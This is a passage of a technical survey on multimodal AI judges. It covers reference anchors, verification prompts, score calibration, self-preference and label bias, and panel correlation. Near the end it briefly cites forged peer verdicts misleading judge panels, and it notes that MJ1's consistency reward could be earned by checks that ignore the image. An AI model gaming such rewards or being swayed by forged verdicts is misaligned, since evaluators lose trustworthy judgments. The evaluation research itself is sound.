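GPT-4o also improved on the other pairs, from 85.3% to 90.1%, so it didn't simply start choosing the less detailed answer more often. About two thirds of its overall gain came from the misleading pairs (0.32 × 19.0 ≈ 6.1 of 9.3 points). With BIRCH, five of the eight judges beat the rule of always choosing the more informative answer, which none of them had beaten before.

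A good deal of bias remains. GPT-4o still chose wrongly on more than half of the misleading pairs. If those pairs made up half of the benchmark, its accuracy would be

0.50 × 90.1 + 0.50 × 45.3 = 67.7%

compared with 55.8% before. Gains were also smaller on VL-RewardBench, between 2.6 and 5.8 points.

Weaker models gained less on MLLM-as-a-Judge too. LLaVA-1.5-13B rose from 56.2% to 59.5% and LLaVA-1.6-34B from 59.0% to 61.5%, probably because their vision was too weak to correct the answers. Weak vision also seems a likelier explanation for Phi-4-multimodal's modest gain than the one Zou and colleagues give, that it had less bias to remove. Phi-4-multimodal and Gemini 2.5 Flash started with almost the same accuracy on misleading pairs, about 39%, so they had about equal room to improve, but Gemini gained 12.7 points there and Phi only 5.3.

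BIRCH roughly doubles the running time. LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B took 7.47 seconds per pair instead of 3.87, because the judge makes an extra call to correct and merge the answers. The added time is acceptable for most benchmarks but matters more in training, where a critic may make 20 comparisons for a single question.

Zou and colleagues' own corrections to the human labels may also have inflated the gains by favouring methods that treat detail as suspect. Results on the original labels would show how much this matters.

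### Why captions and independent answers did worse

Zou and colleagues also tried two simpler references. One was the judge's own caption of the image, and the other was its own answer to the question, which had helped GPT-4o only a little on misleading pairs. GPT-4o's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.8% with the caption and 65.1% with its own answer. Both methods add a step before the verdict, as BIRCH does, so extra computation alone doesn't explain BIRCH's advantage.

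The judge writes the caption without knowing which details will be in dispute, so the caption may omit them. The caption for the park photograph didn't mention whether the name was visible. Nothing in it contradicted the invented name, and the judge accepted the name again.

An independent answer at least addresses the question. The judge answered that no sign in the photograph gave the park's name, and it chose correctly with this answer as its reference. But an independent answer caused the opposite mistake in another case, where one candidate correctly described the position of a "No Stop" sign. The judge rejected the description as unsupported because its own answer had left the position out.

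BIRCH avoids both problems because the anchor covers whatever the candidates mention. It did better than the two alternatives for all eight judges on both benchmarks. The independent answer still raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 67.6% to 69.2% on MLLM-as-a-Judge, and it helped six of the eight judges on VL-RewardBench.

Zou and colleagues had GPT-5 score the anchors and the original answers for correctness. Anchors by Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 4.38 and those by LLaVA-1.5-13B averaged 3.74, while the original answers averaged 3.10 and 3.21. This suggests that even a weak model removes some errors. But an anchor combines the details of two answers, so GPT-5 may have given it credit for detail as well as correctness.

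### Telling the critic to inspect every input

A prompt can also call for an image check without requiring a written reference. Lee and colleagues tried two such prompts on three judges from MM-JudgeBias. The short prompt instructs the judge to examine the image, question and answer without skipping any. The structured prompt has the judge break the question into separate requirements, decide which depend on the image, check the answer against each and then give a score.

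Both prompts helped the two general models. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's overall result rose from 0.660 to 0.694 with the short prompt and to 0.726 with the structured one. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a fine-tuned critic, got worse with the short prompt. The table gives more detail for LLaVA-Critic-7B and GPT-5 mini. Higher is better for both sensitivity and stability.

| Judge and prompt | Sensitivity to a black image | Sensitivity to an unrelated image | Average sensitivity | Average stability | Overall |
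|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, original | 0.111 | 0.183 | 0.370 | 0.916 | 0.612 |
| GPT-5 mini, short | 0.225 | 0.315 | 0.429 | 0.913 | 0.644 |
| GPT-5 mini, structured | 0.372 | 0.399 | 0.449 | 0.889 | 0.645 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, original | 0.238 | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.872 | 0.647 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, short | 0.172 | 0.367 | 0.414 | 0.832 | 0.600 |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B, structured | 0.453 | 0.572 | 0.580 | 0.744 | 0.653 |

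The short prompt was meant to make LLaVA-Critic-7B more sensitive to a missing or unrelated image, but it made the critic less sensitive. The structured prompt is even less like a standard judging prompt, yet it nearly doubled the critic's sensitivity to a black image. This makes it less likely that the short prompt failed because its instructions were unlike those in the critic's fine-tuning data.

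It is still doubtful that the structured prompt helps LLaVA-Critic-7B. Average sensitivity rose by 0.113 and average stability fell by 0.128, so the scores moved more whether or not they should have. The overall result rose slightly only because five of the nine changes in the benchmark test sensitivity and four test stability. If the two averages had equal weight, the result would fall from 0.670 to 0.662. GPT-5 mini would still improve with either prompt under equal weighting.

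These tests are also less demanding than BIRCH, because a judge can notice that an image is black or shows the wrong scene without being able to find one false detail about the right image.

### Answering first and judging conservatively

JUPE tests false answers about the right image, and Cai and colleagues looked for a prompt that would make its judges harder to sway with explanations. They showed ten judges persuasive explanations and tried adding single sentences to the judges' instructions. The two most effective additions were instructions to be conservative about accepting the answer and to work out an answer before checking the candidate's.

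| Condition | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40.2% | 22.5% |
| Explanation, no added instruction | 24.4% | 11.3% |
| Explanation, judge conservatively | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Explanation, answer first | 27.5% | 13.3% |

Both instructions recovered only part of the lost rejections, and both also made judges reject more right answers. Cai and colleagues report improvements of 25% and 13%, which are relative changes equal to 6.0 and 3.1 percentage points. They also report that judges accepted 11% and 12% more right answers, but only compared with judging without explanations. When judges saw the same explanations, the instructions lowered acceptance of right answers from 88.7% to 85.7% and 86.7%.

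The average rates give a discriminability (d′), a measure of how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, of about 0.52 with no added instruction, 0.55 with conservative judging and 0.51 with answering first. The instructions therefore mostly made judges stricter. That is expected when judges are asked to be cautious, but answering first was supposed to help them check the image.

The averages also depend heavily on two small Gemma models, which account for almost three quarters of the gain from conservative judging. Conservative judging raised Gemma 3 12B's rejection rate from 25.8% to 48.5% for wrong answers, but also from 9.8% to 24.8% for right ones. For the other eight judges, the rejection rate for wrong answers rose by only about 2 percentage points on average, and InternVL3.5-8B's fell slightly.

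Answering first did seem to help Gemini 3 Flash, the judge that answered the most questions correctly when asked directly. Its rejection rate rose from 30.8% to 37.4% for wrong answers and hardly changed for right ones (5.2% to 5.4%). GPT-5.4 mini's rejection rate for wrong answers rose only from 13.4% to 14.8%. It had written all the wrong answers in this set, so working out its own answer would often have led it back to the same mistake.

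A one-sentence instruction may also be too weak a test of the idea. JUPE's main format asks only for a verdict, so a judge could follow the instruction without writing down its own answer and having to compare it with the candidate's.

### MJ1's verification steps

Kumar and colleagues make the judge write everything down. Their judge, MJ1, compares two responses that may contain text, images or both. Earlier research suggests that models pay less attention to an image as they generate more text, so MJ1 describes the images first:

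1. It describes what each image shows.
2. It lists the claims that each response makes.
3. It marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with the descriptions.
4. It compares the responses on criteria for the task, such as whether an edit left the rest of the picture alone.
5. It gives each response a score from 1 to 10, with no ties.

There is a trade-off between starting from the answers and starting from the images. BIRCH starts from the answers, so it covers their details, but the judge then checks the image with a possibly false description already in its context. MJ1 starts from the images, which may make its descriptions more faithful, but like the captions in the BIRCH study, they can leave out a detail needed to check a claim.

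Kumar and colleagues tested the steps as a prompt for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, without further training, on 500 pairs from each of two tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2. Accuracy was higher than with open-ended reasoning, rising from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on visual reasoning. If the prompt changed a quarter of the verdicts, the standard error of each gain would be about 2.2 points, so the image editing gain is suggestive and the visual reasoning gain could easily be chance.

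Training made a much bigger difference. The developers fine-tuned the same model on examples of reasoning in this format, then used reinforcement learning (GRPO), with about 70,000 examples in total. Average accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 58.5% for the base model to 77.0%. Accuracy also rose from 57.3% to 73.5% on tasks that mix text and images, even though the training data included no tasks of this kind.

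The reinforcement learning reward has three parts:

reward = format (up to 0.2) + correct verdict (0 or 1) + consistent verdict (0 or 1)

The consistency part of the reward deals with position bias. After MJ1 has judged a pair, the training program swaps responses A and B, including their images, and also swaps them in the descriptions, claims and checks MJ1 has already written. It then deletes the evaluation and scores and has MJ1 write them again. MJ1 gets the point if it still prefers the same response in its new position. Before Kumar and colleagues added this reward, the model chose response A about twice as often as response B; afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often.

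It isn't clear how much of the 18.5-point improvement comes from checking the images. Kumar and colleagues don't report a version trained on the same examples without the verification steps, or one without the consistency reward. Ordinary training on that many labelled pairs might produce much of the gain.

They offer some evidence that consistency depends on the image. When they gave the untrained model the structured prompt, its verdicts were most consistent when it saw the real images, less so with blank ones, and least with images from other examples. Its accuracy was close to chance with the blank and mismatched images. But in the editing task, the images are the outputs being compared, so no judge could do well without them. The test also provides little evidence about whether the trained model relies on the images more than the untrained one does.

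### When the same mistake enters the check

In all these methods, the model that judges the answers also checks the image. If it misperceives the image, it can repeat the error in its check and then treat that error as evidence.

Zou and colleagues found a case of this with BIRCH. The correct answer to a question was 5,200 million, but one candidate gave 5.2 million, and the judge copied the wrong figure into the anchor instead of correcting it. They suggest that the judge either couldn't work out the right figure or was still influenced by the more informative answer while making corrections. An accurate anchor isn't always enough either. When another question asked what a balloon was filled with, the judge had a reliable anchor but still preferred a detailed answer that left out this information.

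MJ1's consistency reward can't catch such errors. Suppose MJ1 wrongly describes the train in response A as having six cars. When the training program swaps the responses, the false description follows that response to its new position, so the preference reverses as it should and MJ1 earns the reward. As described, the reward doesn't require a correct verdict, so a judge that always preferred the longer response would earn it every time. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in principle write coherent checks that ignore the image and still pass, though they think this would be difficult. The reward for correct verdicts discourages such errors, but only on pairs where the image is needed to choose correctly.

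The earlier results from Park and colleagues give a rough idea of how much a self-check could achieve. Nearly half of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's errors were on questions it also got wrong when asked directly. Even a check that used everything the model could see would probably leave most of those errors uncorrected.

A second model could write the check, which should help if it makes different visual mistakes from the judge. Another option is to turn the disputed details into neutral questions, such as "How many cars does the train have?", and have the model answer them without seeing the candidates. This would cover the relevant details, as BIRCH does, without first suggesting an answer. None of the four studies tests this approach.

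It would also help to measure how accurate the judge's checks are. For BIRCH, people could mark each detail in a sample of answers as true or false, then count how many false details the judge corrected, how many it copied into the anchor, and how many true ones it removed. GPT-5's average scores for the anchors don't separate these outcomes.

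## Calibrating scores and separating judge from generator

Even a critic that checks the image makes mistakes, but evaluators can allow for them if they know the error rate. "Calibration" refers to three ways of doing this.

A judge's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. Of the answers it calls 80% likely to be correct, about 80% should be correct. Calibration helps with individual verdicts. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, mentions a framework that uses a judge's confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person. But a calibrated judge can still fail to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In JUPE's main set, 84 of the 180 answers are right, so a judge that gave every answer a 47% chance of being right would be well calibrated.

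Adjusting the threshold changes how readily a judge accepts answers. For example, an evaluator could make JUPE's judges stricter by counting only "definitely correct" as acceptance. Suppose an evaluator could set any threshold for the average judge with plain justifications, and chose one at which the judge rejected 42.4% of wrong answers, the same share as without explanations. With a d′ of 0.61, the judge would then reject about 21% of right answers, close to the original 23.3%. The new threshold would undo the leniency but leave the judge no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, much like JUPE's instruction to judge conservatively.

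A corrected benchmark estimate leaves the individual verdicts alone and adjusts only the overall result.

### From an acceptance rate to a true rate

Suppose a judge accepts a share t of right answers and a share f of wrong ones. If a share θ of a generator's answers are right, the judge's overall acceptance rate is

p = θt + (1 − θ)f

Subtracting f from both sides gives p − f = θ(t − f), so

θ = (p − f) / (t − f)

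In words,

true rate = (observed acceptance − false acceptance) / (true acceptance − false acceptance)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this 1978 correction to language model judges. Evaluators estimate t and f from a calibration set in which every answer has both a human label and a verdict from the judge.

JUPE's average rates show how it works. The table assumes that half of the generator's answers are right.

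| | No explanation | Plain justification |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (t) | 76.7% | 87.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted (f) | 57.6% | 70.3% |
| Observed acceptance (p) | 67.2% | 78.9% |
| Corrected with the no-explanation rates | 50% | 111% |
| Corrected with the rates in the same column | 50% | 50% |

Without explanations, the correction recovers the true rate:

(67.2 − 57.6) / (76.7 − 57.6) ≈ 50%

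When the generator starts explaining its answers, the old values of t and f no longer describe the judge, and the correction returns an impossible 111%.

Evaluators can tell something is wrong when a result is impossible, but a worse generator might produce a plausible one. If only 20% of its answers were right and all came with plain justifications, the judge would accept 73.7%, and the old correction would put the generator's accuracy at 84%. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the calibration whenever the answer format changes, even if the results look reasonable.

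### How many labels the correction needs

The average JUPE judge accepts right answers only 19.1 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The correction divides by this gap, so it multiplies any error in the observed rate by about five.

Errors in the estimates of t and f also make the corrected rate less certain. Suppose an evaluator used JUPE's 180 answers to calibrate one judge with these average rates, then had it judge an unlimited number of new answers. By the variance formula in Lee, Zeng and colleagues, the 95% interval around a corrected rate of 50% would run from about 15% to 85%. If people labelled 180 of the new answers instead, the interval would be much narrower, about 43% to 57%.

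Their formula also shows how accurate a judge must be to help. A judge that is equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be right more than 85% of the time to beat using the same number of human labels directly on the new answers. At 85%, it only matches direct labeling, and only for a generator that is right half the time. At 90%, it helps for generators that are right between 17% and 83% of the time.

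Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena and found none good enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, another text benchmark, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

The correction removed most of the bias on Chatbot Arena. Lee, Zeng and colleagues estimated the win rates of six models with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, using a random 10% of the human-labelled pairs for calibration and the rest for testing. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 points wide, too wide to separate models of similar quality.

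Random splits are also an easy test of calibration, because the calibration and test answers come from the same models. Calibration is useful mainly because an evaluator can label one set of answers and reuse the results for later generators, but this works only if the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the later generators' answers.

### Changes the correction can and can't handle

Lee, Zeng and colleagues compare their method with several others, including the difference correction used in prediction-powered inference, a general way of combining a few human labels with many model predictions. The correction measures the difference between the judge's acceptance rate and the true rate in the calibration set, then subtracts it from later results. With JUPE's rates and a calibration set in which half the answers are right, it subtracts about 17 points.

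| Change after calibration | True rate | Correction using t and f | Difference correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The generator is right more often | 70% | 70% | 54% |
| The generator adds plain justifications | 50% | 111% | 62% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues show in simulations that the correction using t and f still works when the generator improves, because a change in the share of right answers doesn't alter how the judge treats right or wrong ones. Their method, which they describe as unbiased under distribution shift, is unbiased only when the shift leaves t and f the same. Adding explanations changes both. The difference correction then makes the smaller error because it doesn't divide by the small gap between t and f, but neither estimate is usable.

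Evaluators who treat imperfect human labels as the truth measure the judge's agreement with the annotators, not its accuracy (*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, 2026). If 10% of the labels in a balanced calibration set were wrong at random, the average JUPE judge would appear to accept 74.8% of right answers and 59.5% of wrong ones. The correction would then give a score of 75% to a generator with a true rate of 70%.

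The same paper shows how to recover the judge's real rates if the annotators' error rates are known. This works only if the judge's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, given the true answer. If both overlook the same false detail, the method counts their shared mistake as evidence that the judge is accurate.

### Adjusting for length

A judge with a length bias has different values of t and f for long and short answers. Lee, Zeng and colleagues name response length as one factor that may influence a judge, and discuss extending their method to let the error rates depend on such factors. The simplest version is to calibrate long and short answers separately.

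Here is an invented example:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 70% | 40% |
| Long answers | 90% | 70% |
| Half short, half long | 80% | 55% |

Suppose a new generator writes only long answers and half of them are right. The judge accepts 80% of them. With the pooled rates in the last row, the correction gives

(80 − 55) / (80 − 55) = 100%

With the rates for long answers, it gives

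(80 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 50%

Another way to adjust for length is to subtract a fixed penalty for every extra word. This takes less work but is cruder, because some answers are longer for good reason, as in Soumik's truncation pairs. Calibrating within each length group avoids this problem because it uses human labels to determine whether a long answer is right.

Calibrating by length group requires separate labels for each group. Detail and formatting also sway a judge, but dividing the labels by all three would leave few in each group. There is little evidence for any of this in multimodal judging, because Lee, Zeng and colleagues worked with text.

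### Error rates for each generator

Calibration on one generator's answers can also leave a judge's favouritism towards another untouched. In JUPE, GPT-5.4 mini accepted 92.9% of its own right answers and 82.3% of its own wrong ones when they came without explanations. In the smaller test with wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, it accepted 72.0%. Suppose that it accepts 92.9% of right answers from both models, and that an evaluator calibrates it on Gemini's answers and then uses it to score its own, half of which are right. The corrected rate would be

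(87.6 − 72.0) / (92.9 − 72.0) ≈ 75%

This shows that a corrected score can still contain a large model preference, but it isn't an estimate of GPT-5.4 mini's real advantage, because the two sets of answers differ.

To find such differences, evaluators first need to record which model and version produced each output, and any other model that edited the answer or wrote its explanation. They should also record which model supplied the generator's training data, if known, because a judge may favour a generator trained on the judge's outputs.

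Evaluators can then report how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers from each generator. A single accuracy figure for each generator isn't enough, because accepting more right answers can offset accepting more wrong ones. Most of the work is labelling, since estimating the acceptance rate for wrong answers to within five percentage points can take about 380 wrong answers from each generator. For scorers of generated images, evaluators would also want to run the test that holds out whole generators.

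### Hiding the generator's name

Evaluators need to know which model wrote an answer, but the judge usually doesn't need that information. Several text-only studies have found that naming a source for an answer can change the judge's verdict.

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select story ideas rather than write them, so a judge couldn't favour its own writing style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ideas from the same list of 200. The models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

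Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score, but other judges also tended to rate those selections highly. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. They found an average self-preference of 0.003 points (95% interval −0.05 to 0.06). The same analysis with all ten judges gave 0.18 points, so the estimate depends on which judges are included. Another analysis of all ten, which allowed self-preference to vary between judges, found no significant average effect.

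The researchers then paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally and showed them to that judge again, one at a time. The prompt described each as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model", whether or not this was true. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, compared with about 4.5 for those labelled as another model's, regardless of who had made them. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The real source's lack of effect is unsurprising, since the judge had already rated the paired selections almost equally, but the difference between labels is hard to explain by anything other than the labels themselves.

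Labels that name a particular model can have larger effects. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) swapped the ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude labels on texts. Gemini gave its own texts 11% of its preference votes when they were labelled correctly and 51% when they were labelled as Claude's. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), five open judges compared two summaries by the same model, one labelled as written by a language model and the other by a traditional machine learning system. The labels shifted between 29% and 51% of their judgments towards the summary with the more favourable label.

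Even a document's filename can affect its score. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) tested three recent judges on four documents written by Popov, changing only the filename. On a 0–10 scale, filenames that mentioned a language model changed the average score by −0.09 points for GPT-6.1 Sol, +0.12 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and −0.20 for Gemini 4 Argon, compared with human or neutral filenames. The judges did not consistently favor their own model family.

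The effects on single documents were larger than these averages. Claude scored an economics exam answer 0.75 points higher when the label named Claude rather than a rival, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. The direction of the effect could also depend on how the judge received the file. In a small check with the exam answer, the Claude label raised Claude's score when the filename was part of the prompt and lowered it when Popov uploaded the file.

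Not every task shows this effect. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three language models to judge comments containing logical fallacies. Changing the stated source swayed people more than the models, whose judgments stayed fairly stable. The label may matter less when judging a fallacy than when judging the appeal of a story idea, though this is only a guess.

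Hiding which model wrote each answer takes little effort, so it seems worthwhile even if the benefit varies. Evaluators can replace model names with random codes and remove names from filenames, metadata and the answers themselves. This doesn't hide a generator's style, and it won't stop a judge from repeating a visual mistake it made when it generated the answer.

### POMMS and the choice of judges

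Excluding the generator from the judges removes direct self-preference. Also excluding other models by the same developer would still miss preferences between models from different developers, such as the one between GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2. Evaluators could instead use measured preferences, such as those in Philautia-Eval's matrix, to decide which judges to exclude.

Koyama and colleagues combine judges rather than exclude them. Their method, POMMS, scores each caption with a weighted combination of several models' scores. It adds judges one at a time through a search procedure called sequential feature selection, then sets the weights with a simple statistical model. The researchers suggest Elastic Net, a form of regression that keeps weights small and can drop a judge by setting its weight to zero.

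They fitted the weights to human ratings of 26,382 captions from Nebula, a captioning benchmark, and used another 3,298 to choose between panels. The paper doesn't list the final weights, so it is unclear how much each judge contributes.

The table compares single judges with panels of different sizes. Agreement with people is Kendall's τ-b multiplied by 100, where 100 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship.

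| Judge or panel | Agreement on Nebula | Agreement on Flickr8k-Expert | Self-preference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 61.5 | 1.08 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.3 | 54.6 | 1.12 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 54.1 | 54.6 | 3.03 |
| GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-8B | 56.4 | 61.5 | 1.31 |
| The same, plus Eagle2-9B | 56.6 | 62.7 | 0.45 |
| The same, plus LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 56.6 | 60.6 | −0.19 |
| The same, plus DeepSeek-VL2 | 56.4 | 59.0 | 0.15 |
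| The same, plus Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.52 |
| The same, plus Phi-3.5-Vision | 57.0 | 59.6 | 0.42 |

Koyama and colleagues prefer the five-judge panel because its self-preference score is closest to zero. They say the panel maintains its agreement with people, which is true on Nebula. But on Flickr8k-Expert, which they didn't use to fit the weights, its agreement is 2.5 points lower than GPT-4o's. The three-judge panel looks like a better compromise, since it beats GPT-4o on both benchmarks and its self-preference score is less than half as large.

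The low score for the five-judge panel also hides some variation. The panel's standardised scores were 0.67 for captions by DeepSeek-VL2 and −0.90 for those by LLaVA-OneVision, although both models belong to the panel. Both scores are smaller than the 2.00 and 1.83 that the two models gave themselves.

Part of the improvement comes from the score itself, which compares a judge with the average of the judges. A panel that averages several of them will therefore score near zero, even if they all overrate the same generator. A fairer test would compare the panel's scores for each generator with human ratings of the same captions.

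### Why nine judges can be worth two

A panel reduces errors only to the extent that its members make different ones. Suppose that n judges have errors of equal variance σ², with an average correlation ρ between them. The variance of their average error is

(σ² / n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

A panel of independent judges would have a variance of σ² divided by the number of judges. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

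effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Kohli applied this to nine models from seven families. They judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 judges

Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

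The majority vote of a nine-judge panel was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Identifying the best judge requires labels, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice without them. But agreement among its members is weaker evidence than it looks. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

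Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many cases on which people disagree. But ambiguity can't explain all of them, because the panel was still equivalent to only 2.7 judges on the cases where at least 80% of people agreed.

Other studies report similar figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open judges are equivalent to 3.5 independent ones. *SynthAVE* (2026), which concerns labels for online shopping data, estimates that 21 combinations of model and prompt are equivalent to about 2.6. Its panel still outperformed every individual judge, so using a panel can help even when the judges share errors.

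The studies disagree about how much choosing judges from different families helps. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between judges was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, so a new family added more than a new prompt. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and the three most similar pairs all came from different developers. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the panel's effective number of judges from 2.2 to 1.9.

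Multimodal judges also share errors. Shu (2026), in *Forged Peer Judgments Mislead Multimodal LLM Judge Panels*, studied seven judges from seven developers. In 61.5% of the wrong verdicts that Shu classified, the same judge was also wrong without the image, so misleading wording may be a common source of error. Adding another judge with the same weakness would do little to correct these errors. Letting judges read one another's verdicts is also risky, because Shu found that forged peer verdicts can mislead a multimodal panel.

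The formula also leaves out any bias that all the judges share equally, such as a fixed bonus for longer answers, which averaging can't reduce.

Evaluators can account for shared errors by treating the panel as one judge. They would measure how often its majority verdict accepts right and wrong answers from each generator, then use those rates in the correction. They should also count each answer once when calculating the uncertainty. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs produce 1,000 votes, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* shows that treating those votes as independent can change the conclusion of a statistical test.
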